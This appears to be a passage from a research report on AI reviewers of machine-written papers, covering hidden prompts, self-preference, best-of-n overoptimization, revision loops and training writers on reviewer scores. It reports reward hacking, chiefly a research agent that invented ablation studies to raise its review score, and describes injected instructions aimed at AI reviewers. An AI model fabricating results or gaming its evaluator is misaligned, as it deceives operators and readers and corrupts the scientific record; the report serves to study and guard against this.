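An agent could also introduce hidden text by accident. A system that starts from an existing paper, as AppliedScientist does, could carry over hidden text from the original. If the operator then kept the highest-scoring draft, a draft with a working hidden prompt would have an advantage. A reviewer that searches for related work could also take in a prompt from someone else's paper, since old versions remain on arXiv. These routes are plausible but undocumented, and they are a reason to screen the papers a system reads as well as those it writes.

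Operators have better evidence than conferences do, because they can keep the source files and a record of every edit. They can search the source for commands that change the colour, size or position of text, and find out which step added them. They can also let the agent supply only the text and figures, and have a fixed program produce the PDF. If a check finds a hidden prompt, the operator should discard the scores of that draft and of any later draft containing it, and not train on them.

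An operator can test these checks by adding a hidden instruction to a test paper, asking for an unusual but harmless word in the review, and running the paper through the whole system. If the screening doesn't flag the paper, it has missed the hidden text. If the word appears in the review, the model received the instruction and followed it. A review without the word is less informative, because the model may have received the instruction without following it, and might follow a different one.

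## Choosing a reviewer model that does not favour the author model

An operator who has screened a paper for hidden text still has to choose a language model to review it. The model that wrote the paper is often the convenient choice because the agent already runs on it, but it may show self-preference, the tendency to rate its own text, or text from related models, higher than independent judges would. A model can do this without identifying the text as its own, for example by favouring a style that it also uses, whoever the author is.

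One high score is not enough to show self-preference, because the paper may be good or the reviewer may be lenient with everyone. A tester needs at least two author models and two reviewer models to separate these explanations.

### Measuring self-preference

Suppose that models A and B each write a batch of papers on the same topics, and that each model then reviews both batches. These are invented average scores on a scale of 1 to 10:

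| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by A | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Papers by B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Average | 6.75 | 5.25 | 6.0 |

Model A's papers average one point more than model B's, and reviewer A gives 1.5 points more on average than reviewer B. If nothing else affected the scores, each score would equal the author's average plus the reviewer's average minus the overall average. For model A reviewing its own papers, that is 6.5 + 6.75 − 6.0 = 7.25. The actual score is 7.5, which is 0.25 higher. Model B's score for its own papers is also 0.25 above the prediction, and the other two scores are 0.25 below it. The own-model premium is the average score the models give their own papers minus the average they give each other's, which is 6.25 − 5.75 = 0.5 points.

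Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applies the same calculation to larger tables. The score *y<sub>ij</sub>* that reviewer *j* gives to text by author *i* is

*y<sub>ij</sub>* = μ + *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e<sub>ij</sub>*,

where μ is the overall level, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the appeal of the author's text to all reviewers, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the reviewer's leniency and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is noise. The own-model premium, γ, applies only where the author and the reviewer are the same model.

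In the example, B scores A's papers above its own, but the premium is still positive because A's papers lead by 1.5 points with reviewer A and by only 0.5 with reviewer B. A ranking therefore cannot rule out self-preference. The table can't show which reviewer favours its own papers, since the same scores would result if A added a full point to its own papers and B added nothing, or the reverse. Human scores for the same papers would help to settle this. They would also show whether both reviewers overrate an author, which the formula would count as part of that author's appeal.

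A difference in how reviewers use the scale can look like self-preference. If reviewer *j*'s scores rise by λ*<sub>j</sub>* for each point of quality *q*, a two-by-two table will show a premium of

½(λ<sub>A</sub> − λ<sub>B</sub>)(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)

even if neither model favours itself. A model that both writes better papers and tells good papers from bad ones more sharply will therefore seem biased. Real reviewers differ in this way. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers scored accepted ICLR 2026 papers 1.53 points above rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for a GPT reviewer and close to zero for Llama and Qwen. A tester can check for this problem by having every reviewer score the same set of human papers with known decisions.

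When testing for a premium, the number of models matters more than the number of papers. To check whether a premium could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigns which reviewer counts as each author's "own" model and recalculates γ for every possible assignment. Five models allow 120 assignments, but two models allow only two, so a two-model study can't produce a p-value below 0.5. He estimates that a study with five models and 200 comparisons per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a premium of 5 percentage points. Increasing the comparisons to 3,000 per cell raises that chance to 85%, about the same as using eight models with 200 comparisons per cell (86%). An operator who only wants to choose between two particular models doesn't need to generalize to others and can test the difference across papers instead.

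### Why a model might favour its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models favour their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by the other models. They asked each model, in separate questions, which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognized their own summaries, and found that self-preference increased linearly with recognition.

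Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary that carried their own name, but there was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2. Labels can evidently affect a model's preference, and removing the names of models and agents from a paper before review takes almost no effort.

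A model's ability to recognize its own writing without a label is less likely to explain review scores. An AI reviewer usually reads one paper at a time, and all three models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when shown only one summary. In that setting, GPT-4 usually denied having written a summary, even when it had. Żatuchin reports that Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

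A second explanation is that models prefer text that they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and it tends to assign high probabilities to its own text. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that AI judges gave higher scores to predictable text regardless of who wrote it. He also cites Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who rewrote both answers in a comparison into one style and found that self-preference fell by a third to a half, which suggests that style explains much of the effect but not all of it. Predictability probably does not fully explain the preference for papers either, since the most successful abstracts in the Oxford rewriting study were slightly less predictable to GPT-2 XL than the originals. However, GPT-2 XL was not one of the reviewers, and a newer model might find different text predictable.

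A reviewer model could also favour related models because they share training data. A company may train several models on much the same data, and a developer may train one model on text that another has generated. Żatuchin reports that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of relation and found that judges favoured related models. He also cites Awuni and colleagues (2026), who had judges from four families of open-weight models score output from all four families, but never their own output. Judges still favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Choosing a different model from the same company may therefore not be enough, although none of these studies used research papers.

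### Tests on research writing

*LLM-REVal* compared 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with 100 papers that an agent wrote from the same keywords. The agent used DeepSeek models and predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments. On a scale of 1 to 10, a reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 gave the agent's papers an average of 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. The agent's paper won 66% of the pairs and lost 26%. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the reviewer accepted 78% of the agent's papers and 49% of the human ones.

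Thirteen people, three of them co-authors, then compared the 15 pairs in which the reviewer's scores most favoured the agent's paper. Two people judged each pair without knowing which paper was which. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the agent's in 33.3%. With only 30 judgments, that is not clearly different from an even split. The pairs with the largest score gaps are also the most likely to contain large random errors by the reviewer, so the sample probably exaggerates how much the reviewer and the human judges disagree. But the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers, which should have made the judges less likely to prefer those papers.

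The agent's advantage doesn't seem to come from the reviewer favouring papers written by a model from its own family. On three of the ten topics, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also reviewed the papers. The agent's papers outscored the human papers by 0.26 points when DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them, 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.35 with Gemini. DeepSeek-R1 therefore favoured DeepSeek's papers no more than the other two reviewers did on average (0.265). Style is a more likely cause. When a model polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the original gap between human and AI papers.

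*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a similar result for abstracts with a larger set of models. Five language models wrote descriptions of products, films and research papers, and the same five models then chose between each AI description and a human one. For products, people chose GPT-4's text 36% of the time, while the models chose it 77% to 95% of the time.

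In Żatuchin's reanalysis of the data, models chose AI-written abstracts in 60.5% of comparisons when they had written them themselves and 61.5% when another model had. The difference was −1.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to 2.7. The models therefore preferred AI-written abstracts but did not favour their own. By his estimate, the test had an 88% chance of detecting an own-model preference of 5 points. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on his business, but he worked from public counts that others can check. The main limits are that the models date from 2024 or earlier and that they chose between two abstracts rather than scoring papers.

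Newer models show the same pattern on longer documents. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), three AI systems and a human author wrote research proposals. Human reviewers scored all four authors at about 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI proposals an average of 4.47 and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The study concludes that neither AI reviewer favoured its own vendor's model, because both scored ChatGPT's proposals highest. As the invented example shows, reviewers can produce that ranking and still give their own vendor's proposals a premium. A premium could also be hard to detect in scores near the maximum, such as the 4.9 to 5.0 that both reviewers gave the AI proposals for clarity.

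Published conference reviews show that a difference in scale can look like favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using word frequencies to identify text written with AI help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews were more generous than other reviews by 0.25 points for human papers and by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. This 0.38-point gap looks like a preference for AI writing, but it was only 0.10 points (p = 0.058) among the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review.

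Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the original difference to leniency towards weak papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of papers that a human reviewer scored 3 or lower, but 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. When the researchers had GPT-4o write complete reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. Compared with human scores, its reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.63 points across ICLR 2025 submissions, but not among accepted papers. A reviewer that gives everything a 6 or 7 will seem to favour any group that people score low. The operator of a research agent that writes weak papers will still get scores that are too high, whatever the reason.

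None of these studies had several model families write full papers and several families review them. LLM-REVal used author models from only one family, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell which model had helped with a text. A reviewer model could therefore still slightly favour full papers written by the same model.

### When a model's own work is better

A strong model may prefer its own work because the work is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right every time. The formula above allows for this, because high ratings from all reviewers raise *a<sub>i</sub>* and not γ. Many studies report only how often a model prefers its own text, which mixes deserved preference with bias.

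*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately and preferred their own more often. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. This figure partly reflects weak competition, because even a judge that always chose its own answer would usually be right against a model that rarely solved the problems.

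When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own 86% of the time on the mathematics problems and 73% of the time on the factual questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to make this mistake more often than weaker ones. Chen and colleagues found that having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

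Apparent self-preference may come from misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that has made a mistake in a problem will probably find the same mistake convincing in another model's answer. Żatuchin reports that when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for each judge's usual voting behaviour, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference remained. He also cites Yang and colleagues (2026), who gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight judges favoured their own answers, and nine favoured the other model's. An operator therefore can't know even the direction of the bias without testing the specific models.

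A reviewer model can accept a research agent's flawed work either because it favours the author model or because it shares the author model's misunderstanding. If the author model misunderstands a statistical test, a reviewer that runs on the same model may well accept the misuse. This risk is a better reason to choose a different model than favouritism, whose measured effect on reviews of research writing is small.

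Paper quality has no answer key, but planted errors give an operator some known flaws to check reviews against. The operator can test for favouritism by inserting the same kinds of error into papers by models A and B, having both models review all the papers, and seeing whether each misses more errors in its own papers than the other model does. To test whether a reviewer shares the author model's misunderstandings, the operator needs errors that the agent made by itself and that people have confirmed.

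### What another family changes

Choosing a reviewer from another company is a simple precaution, and it matters most when an operator compares writer models. If a reviewer favours its own model family by 0.3 points, an agent can gain 0.3 points just by switching to a writer from that family. When two versions of an agent use the same writer, the bias raises both scores equally and cancels out of the comparison, as general leniency does.

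Using the same model family to write and review papers also makes published results harder to interpret. The main experiment in LLM-REVal used DeepSeek models for writing, revising and reviewing. BadScientist used OpenAI models to write its invented papers and to review them, so its acceptance rates may partly reflect a preference for papers from the same family. The same preference may account for part of the larger gains that GPT reviewers gave to Baumann and colleagues' rewritten papers.

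An operator who changes the reviewer has to measure the new one's leniency. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave papers at the conference an average score of 2.30, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.23 on the conference's scale. An acceptance threshold set for one reviewer therefore cannot be reused for another. The operator can convert between two reviewers' scores by having both score the same older papers.

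Choosing a reviewer from a different model family does much less to reduce errors that all the families make. Baumann and colleagues argue that human biases are spread over people with different expertise and partly cancel out in a panel, while models trained on similar data are likely to share theirs. For example, models from several families inflate scores. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT averaged 6.8 and Llama and Qwen both averaged 7.9. Models also share a sensitivity to tone, as all six reviewing models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested scored cautiously worded versions of papers significantly below the originals.

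*LLM-REVal* concludes that AI reviewers undervalue papers about risks, bias and other negative topics. It bases this on the roughly 5% of human papers that stayed below the acceptance threshold after five revisions, whichever of four models reviewed them. This evidence is thin, because the original human reviewers had scored these papers at about 5 out of 10, no higher than the AI reviewers did.

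Two good judges should agree, so agreement between AI reviewers is not itself an error. But in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Noise in the human scores probably explains part of this difference. The rest may come from real faults that people overlook, or from bias that the models share.

Comparing model families with one another cannot detect a bias that they all share. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether AI reviewers had found planted errors. If family makes no difference, the judge from the reviewer's own family should be the odd one out in about a third of two-to-one splits. The audit found no family preference large enough to matter. But if all three judges gave AI reviewers too much credit, they would agree with one another, and this test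 counts only disagreements.

Litvak's test on psychology papers showed that models from different families still make some different mistakes. A panel of models from several families is therefore a reasonable safeguard against mistakes that only one model makes, but measuring any bias the whole panel shares requires human judgments.

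## Selecting and revising papers by their review score

Even a reviewer that favours no model will overrate a paper that an operator has picked for its high score. Every review score contains some error, and the highest score in a batch probably contains a large error in the paper's favour. This happens even if the agent never cheats and nobody revises the paper.

### Keeping the best of many papers

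Suppose an agent writes *n* papers whose review scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and the operator keeps the paper with the highest score. On average, that paper's score is E[max] standard deviations above the mean, where E[max] is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its quality is on average only *r* × E[max] standard deviations above the mean, because each additional standard deviation in score corresponds, on average, to only *r* standard deviations in quality.

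Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores, which gives one value for *r*. The last column uses 0.4 to allow for noise in the human scores.

| Papers written | Rise in score, E[max] | Rise in quality, *r* = 0.15 | Rise in quality, *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.49 | 1.30 |

The rise in score is the same whatever *r* is, so its size doesn't measure quality. For example, if The AI Scientist's 38 papers on diffusion models were all equally good and their scores were normally distributed, the highest score would still be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average.

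The correlation of 0.15 understates how well the AI score tracks quality, because it compares AI scores with single human scores, which are noisy. The calculation used earlier for the Stanford reviewer gives a correlation of 0.15/√0.14, or about 0.4, between the AI score and the consensus of a large human panel, where 0.14 is the correlation between two human reviewers in the same sample. Replacing 0.14 with the 0.18 that Baumann and colleagues found across all ICLR 2026 papers gives about 0.35. Both estimates are rough, and "quality" here means what a large panel would think, including any biases its members share.

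The correction changes the unit from the standard deviation of single scores to that of a large panel's consensus, which varies less from paper to paper, so it does not mean that people would give the selected paper a higher score. If single human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, then under either value of *r*, people would be expected to score the paper selected as the best of 100 about 0.75 points above an average one.

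The best-scoring of 100 papers still has about a 14% chance of being below average in quality at *r* = 0.4, and about a 35% chance at *r* = 0.15. For a single agent, *r* may well be lower than for ICLR submissions, because papers from one agent probably differ less in quality while the reviewer's random errors stay as large. Selection is more useful with a more accurate reviewer. At the Stanford reviewer's estimated correlation of 0.66 with the human consensus, selecting the best of 100 papers would raise quality by about 1.7 standard deviations.

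### When quality starts to fall

In this simple model, selecting by score always improves quality on average, however weak the correlation. In practice, quality sometimes rises at first and then falls while the score keeps rising. Machine learning researchers call this overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization in language models that answer questions and follow written instructions. Developers often train such models with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers it would score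 higher. They then optimized answers against these smaller models, either by keeping the highest-scoring of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, which trains the answering model to earn higher scores.

The gold scores followed two curves:

*R*<sub>bon</sub>(*d*) = *d*(α<sub>bon</sub> − β<sub>bon</sub>*d*) for best-of-*n* selection,

*R*<sub>RL</sub>(*d*) = *d*(α<sub>RL</sub> − β<sub>RL</sub> log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

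*R* is the average gold score after optimization minus the average before it. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The constant α sets how strongly quality rises, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. The logarithm is natural.

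For best-of-*n* selection, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so its square root, *d*, is about 1.9 for 100 candidates and 2.4 for 1,000. Under the joint normal model, quality rises almost linearly with *d*, which corresponds to the α term alone. With the β term, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and beyond *d* = α/β the selected answer is worse on average than one picked at random. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, quality would peak at about 1,400 candidates. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

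Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they were harder to overoptimize. A larger answering model gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance *d* than best-of-*n* selection to achieve the same gain, so *d* is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

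Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimization producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the score cannot explain the fall. They show that if the score equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly than the score does.

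An automated reviewer could learn to reward papers that include ablation studies, which are experiments that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. It would judge human-written papers reasonably well, because people who report an ablation have usually done extra work. But it would overrate papers from an agent that has learned to describe ablations without running them.

Gao and colleagues did not study paper reviewers, so their curves cannot be used to determine a safe number of candidate papers. They also warn that the curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which their 2022 models were not.

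In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in quality for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted well. A quadratic curve in *d* had a similar error, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

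Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the human data behind a reward model limits the gain. In their theoretical model, the gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot add quality, because the data contain no more information about what people prefer.

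They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. As the number of comparisons, *M*, grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain in quality grew roughly with √log *M*, although log *M* fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, increasing *M* from 1,000 to a million would raise it by only about 41%. Training a reviewer on many more past reviews may therefore let an operator safely optimize against it only slightly further.

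### Revising in response to a reviewer

Overoptimization can also occur without any training, when a model revises a text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), language models edited 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay. After five rounds, three human annotators scored each version using the same criteria.

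With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are old, so the size of the effect is probably out of date.

The history of earlier drafts and feedback affected the gap between model and human scores more than the rewriting did. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays without this history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also not statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. With only 23 essays per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap, but giving the reviewer each draft without the history is an easy precaution.

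### AI and human scores for ACL papers

*Review Arcade*, by Hans Ole Hatzel, Sebastian Steindl and Jan Strich, applies a similar loop to research papers. The study used 984 papers submitted to the reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), about a third of which were rejected. Reviewers there give an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Five language models reviewed every paper with five prompts, which ranged from a one-line request to detailed instructions for a strict senior reviewer.

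With the best prompt for each model, GPT-5.4-mini's and GPT-5.4's scores differed from a paper's average human score by 0.70 and 0.71 points on average. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have reduced the difference to 0.64. But a constant score can't rank papers, and the models' scores did give some information about which papers people preferred. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.276 with human scores, compared with 0.312 between two human reviewers.

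These correlations overstate the models' agreement with human reviewers for two reasons. Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the human score closest to it, which favours the AI whenever a paper has several human reviews. They also picked the best of five prompts using the same papers, which inflates the result just as picking the best of five papers by score inflates that paper's score. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.180, and the other models' were between 0.103 and 0.189. The human figure is also uncertain, because only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review.

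No prompt worked best for every model, and the one-line prompt did surprisingly well. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest error of any model with its best prompt (0.58 points), but the largest when averaged over all prompts (0.89). An operator who uses a plausible prompt without testing it could get either result.

Scores also changed when the model and prompt stayed the same. Hatzel and colleagues ran the three open-weight models three times on each paper. On average across models and prompts, scores varied for 36.9% of papers, and by more than half a point for 20.0%. Qwen-3.6-35B was the least stable, with scores that varied for 51.5% to 84.7% of papers, depending on the prompt.

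### Ten rounds of review and editing

Hatzel and colleagues chose Qwen for the revision experiment because it was cheap and its agreement with human scores varied relatively little between prompts. In each of ten rounds, Qwen reviewed the paper, and an editing model then made one change in response to one criticism. The "cosmetic" setting allowed edits such as clarification and restructuring, but no change of meaning. The "default" setting followed Baumann and colleagues' rewriting prompt, without the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. In the third setting, the editing model could also invent experiments, results and citations.

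As a control, Qwen also rescored the unedited papers ten times. The table compares each paper's first score with its last.

| Setting | Score rose | No change | Score fell | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, rescored | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 |
| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

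(Cohen's *d* is the average change in score divided by a standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

According to the study's abstract, revision raised the scores of up to 35% of papers. Most of these scores would probably have risen anyway, since 27.1% of unedited papers also scored higher the second time. Cosmetic editing had a real effect, but one much smaller than 35%. Compared with the control, the share of papers whose scores rose was about nine percentage points higher, and the share whose scores fell was about six points lower.

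Rejected papers gained more from cosmetic editing, with scores rising for 42.4% of them and falling for 18.9%. When Qwen rescored the same papers unedited, slightly more scores fell than rose, so the gain is not simply a return to the average after unlucky first scores. Rejected papers have more room to rise, and they may also have more unclear passages for an editor to fix.

Hatzel and colleagues are unsure whether to call this gaming. Many of the cosmetic edits clarified a point, but others restructured the paper, which can make it substantially better. No human reviewers scored the edited papers.

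The default setting had only a very small effect, although it was based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt. They had a GPT model rewrite the whole paper at once, while the editor here made ten separate changes. Qwen's scores are also unstable, which makes small gains hard to detect.

This test used each paper's last draft. An operator who instead keeps the highest-scoring draft, as in AppliedScientist, combines revision with selection. With a reviewer this unstable, many papers would then seem to improve even if the edits did nothing. To measure how much of a gain comes from selection, an operator can score the original paper as many times as the revised drafts and keep its highest score too.

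### Why permission to fabricate helped so little

Inventing results raised scores half as much as cosmetic edits did, and almost only for rejected papers. Hatzel and colleagues had expected a large increase and offer two explanations for the result. Invented material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, which may have lowered its score in the next review. The editing model's safety training may also have made it less likely to invent substantial evidence. The model almost always described additional experiments or comparisons and seldom altered results or made up supporting evidence.

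The contradiction explanation fits the results for BadScientist's invented papers, which were internally consistent. An editor that inserts one experiment at a time can easily leave the abstract, tables and discussion unchanged. The safety-training explanation is less convincing because describing an experiment that nobody ran is already fabrication, although the model may have avoided only the most blatant kinds. Hatzel and colleagues did not test either explanation, for example by checking whether the reviews complained about contradictions.

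The percentages reported for this setting fit a sample of about 660 papers, not 984. If the missing papers were ones that the model refused to edit or failed to finish, the result may not represent the full set.

Qwen was the only reviewer model that scored the revised papers, so the gains could be specific to Qwen and might be smaller or larger with a different reviewer. In other experiments, rewritten papers often scored higher with other models too, so the gains probably do not depend entirely on Qwen, but this test cannot confirm that.

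### Invented ablations in a working research agent

Jr. AI Scientist, a research agent developed mainly at the University of Tokyo, starts from a published paper and its code (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*). A coding agent tries to improve the published method until it beats the original results, then runs ablation studies. The system then writes a paper, which its writing agent revises in three rounds, each time with comments from the AI reviewers built for The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o.

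During development, when a review criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Nobody had told the agent to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer was given only the manuscript, so it could not detect that the experiments had never been run.

Miyai and colleagues do not report how often this happened or how much the scores rose. Because the reviewer is noisy, some of the increases may have been due to chance. Still, they could compare the papers with the experimental files, so the evidence that the agent invented ablations is much stronger than the evidence that doing so raised the scores.

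They tried two remedies. They told the agent not to invent data or results, even if a reviewer asked for an experiment it could not provide. They also gave it a structured summary of every real experiment, with its settings and results. The summary was particularly important because, despite the instruction, the agent tended to keep inventing results unless it had enough real ones to draw on.

Neither remedy solved the problem. Two of the three papers that Miyai and colleagues released still describe supplementary experiments that the agent never ran. These made-up experiments tend to appear in ablations and further analysis, which readers check less carefully than the main results.

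The design of the loop probably contributed. The reviewer's comments arrive after the experimental stage, so when they request another ablation, the writing agent can do little but ignore the request, explain why it cannot comply, or make something up. AppliedScientist and ARIS can run new experiments as they revise, which lets them answer such a request honestly but does not guarantee that they will. If an agent cannot run more experiments, its operator should not discard a draft because it leaves a criticism unanswered.

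The Jr. AI Scientist agent wrote 18 papers, six for each of three published papers. A team member who knew the original work well read each group of six, checked the code and results, and chose the best one. DeepReviewer, a reviewing model that had not advised the agent, gave all 18 papers an average of 5.30 on a scale of 1 to 10 and the three chosen papers an average of 5.75. Miyai and colleagues compare the 5.75 with other systems' scores, but 5.30 is a better estimate of what the agent usually produces.

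In one group, the chosen paper scored 6, while two others scored 6.25 and 6.50. Miyai and colleagues read the higher-scoring papers and found more invented numbers and claims in them than in the one they had chosen, so choosing by score would have picked a less truthful paper. This is only one group of six, and a difference of half a point could be noise, but overoptimization would produce the same pattern, with some papers near the top of the range scoring well because they claim more than the agent found.

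## Training a paper-writing model on a learned reviewer's scores

Selecting and revising drafts by score leaves the writer model unchanged. An operator can instead train the writer itself on the scores.

### The training loop

A developer trains a reviewer model on human reviews to predict the scores people would give. A writer model then drafts several papers from the same starting material, and the reviewer scores them. Training makes the writer more likely to produce the higher-scoring drafts and less likely to produce the lower-scoring ones. The updated writer produces new drafts, and the process repeats.

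In principle, training a writer on a reviewer's scores can exploit the reviewer's errors more than selecting among drafts can. An operator who keeps the best of 100 drafts can only choose among papers that the writer would have produced anyway. If the reviewer badly overrates a feature that appears in one draft in a million, selection will almost never find it. Training can reach that feature in stages, because each round starts from a writer that already produces more of what the reviewer rewards.

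Training and selection also exploit different kinds of error. The best of 100 drafts scores highest partly by luck, which does not carry over to the next paper. Training uses many comparisons, so random errors mostly cancel out, while the effects of anything the reviewer consistently overrates add up. Suppose a turn of phrase adds 0.1 points to scores that otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.7. A draft with the phrase would outscore one without it about 54% of the time, which hardly matters in a single choice. Over 1,384 such comparisons, the draft with the phrase would score higher about 750 times and lower about 635 times. Chance would rarely produce a margin that large, so the writing model could learn the phrase and use it in every later paper.

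Training on a learned reviewer's scores also strengthens good research habits if the reviewer rewards them. But a paper-writing model that cannot run experiments has far more ways to improve the text than to improve the research.

### How CycleResearcher works

The most complete published example is CycleResearcher, which Weng and colleagues built from open models and two datasets. Review-5k contains 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and more than 16,000 reviewer comments. Research-14k contains papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences between 2022 and 2024. It has 12,696 papers for training and 802 later ones for testing. Each of these papers comes with an outline and the abstracts of the works it cites.

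Weng and colleagues fine-tuned a 123-billion-parameter model on Review-5k to create the reviewer, CycleReviewer. It writes several reviews of a paper, from harshest to most favourable, and then a senior reviewer's recommendation. The paper's score is the average of the simulated reviewers' overall scores, on a scale of 1 to 10.

On test papers, CycleReviewer's score differed by 0.92 points from the average of all but one of the human reviewers, compared with 1.16 for a single human reviewer. Weng and colleagues call this a 26.89% reduction in error, but the two figures give about 21%. The comparison also favours the model, because a single human score contains noise that a prediction of the average can leave out. CycleReviewer matched 74% of the conference's decisions, compared with 75% for a single human reviewer and 45% to 53% for general-purpose models that the researchers only prompted.

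The paper-writing model comes in three sizes, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues first fine-tuned each on Research-14k to turn a list of references into a full paper. The model outlines the motivation and main idea, writes everything up to the method section, then outlines the experiments and writes them up with invented results.

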